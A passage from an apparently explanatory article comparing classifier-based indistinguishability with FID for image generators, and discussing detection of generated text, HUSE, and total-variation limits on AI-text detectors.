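| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 0.14 | 93% | 42.62 |
| StyleGAN2-lite | 0.08 | 96% | 19.26 |
| Convolutional variational autoencoder | 0.01 | 99.5% | 182.67 |

DCGAN ranks first by indistinguishability but fifth by FID. These ranks exaggerate the disagreement, because the first four generators differ by only 2.5 points of accuracy. The disagreement is clearer for StyleGAN2-lite, which ranks third by FID even though the classifier separates its pictures from real ones with 96% accuracy. Only about 0.2% of the real pictures in the study had a generated picture close to them, so this generator covers very little of the data, which may explain the classifier's high accuracy.

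Across all nine generators, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.76 on CIFAR-10, 0.80 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), and −0.1 on MNIST. The Wasserstein GAN had the best FID on MNIST but an indistinguishability of 0.00, so a classifier separated its digits from real ones almost perfectly. A faint but consistent flaw could cause this if it barely affects the features that FID uses.

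FID can still distinguish between generators when classifier accuracy has reached its limit. The three autoencoders on CIFAR-10 all scored 0.01 or less on indistinguishability, but their FIDs ranged from 183 to 375. However, a perfect generator has no fixed FID on a finite sample. Rafi and colleagues rejected FID for this reason, since the FID between two random halves of a real dataset varies by dataset. A classifier should score 50% on two such halves for any dataset.

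### Generated text

Simionescu and Costa also tested news headlines from three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The headlines' indistinguishability was 0.04 to 0.09, meaning that classifiers separated them from real headlines with 95.5% to 98% accuracy. Current language models are far stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to how detectable generated text is in 2026.

HUSE, an older measure for text, also doubles a classifier's error rate, but its classifier receives only two numbers for each sentence: the probability the language model gives it and people's average rating of how typical it is. People can recognise awkward sentences but can't easily notice when a model keeps producing the same few good ones, which shows up in the model's probabilities. If the ratings tracked the true probability of human sentences exactly, these two numbers would be enough for the best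 possible classifier, because its decision depends only on how probable a sentence is in human text and under the model. Real ratings are much cruder, and the necessary model probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

TV limits how well any detector can do on a single text. The AUC bound from the preceding section, which Li and colleagues also prove, holds for any score on any kind of data, including text.

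If the total variation distance between human and generated essays is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595 or an accuracy above 55%. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, so one that wrongly flags 1% of human writers would catch at most 11% of generated essays.

The limit is much weaker for someone who has many texts from one source. Suppose n texts are independent, and all are human or all are generated. The overlap ∫ min(p, q) is 1 − TV, and it is at most ∫ √(pq), which in turn is at most √(1 − TV²). For n independent texts, ∫ √(pq) is raised to the power n, so

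TV for n texts ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

If the TV is 0.1 for one text, this gives a TV of at least 0.39 for 100 texts and 0.99 for 1,000. The best detector would be right at least 69% of the time with 100 texts and 99% with 1,000. But texts by one author are rarely independent, and a real detector doesn't know the two distributions.

An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. If a group makes up 10% of the human writers, a detector with an overall false alarm rate of 1% could wrongly flag up to 10% of that group. Testing the detector separately on each group would reveal such differences, if each group has enough texts.
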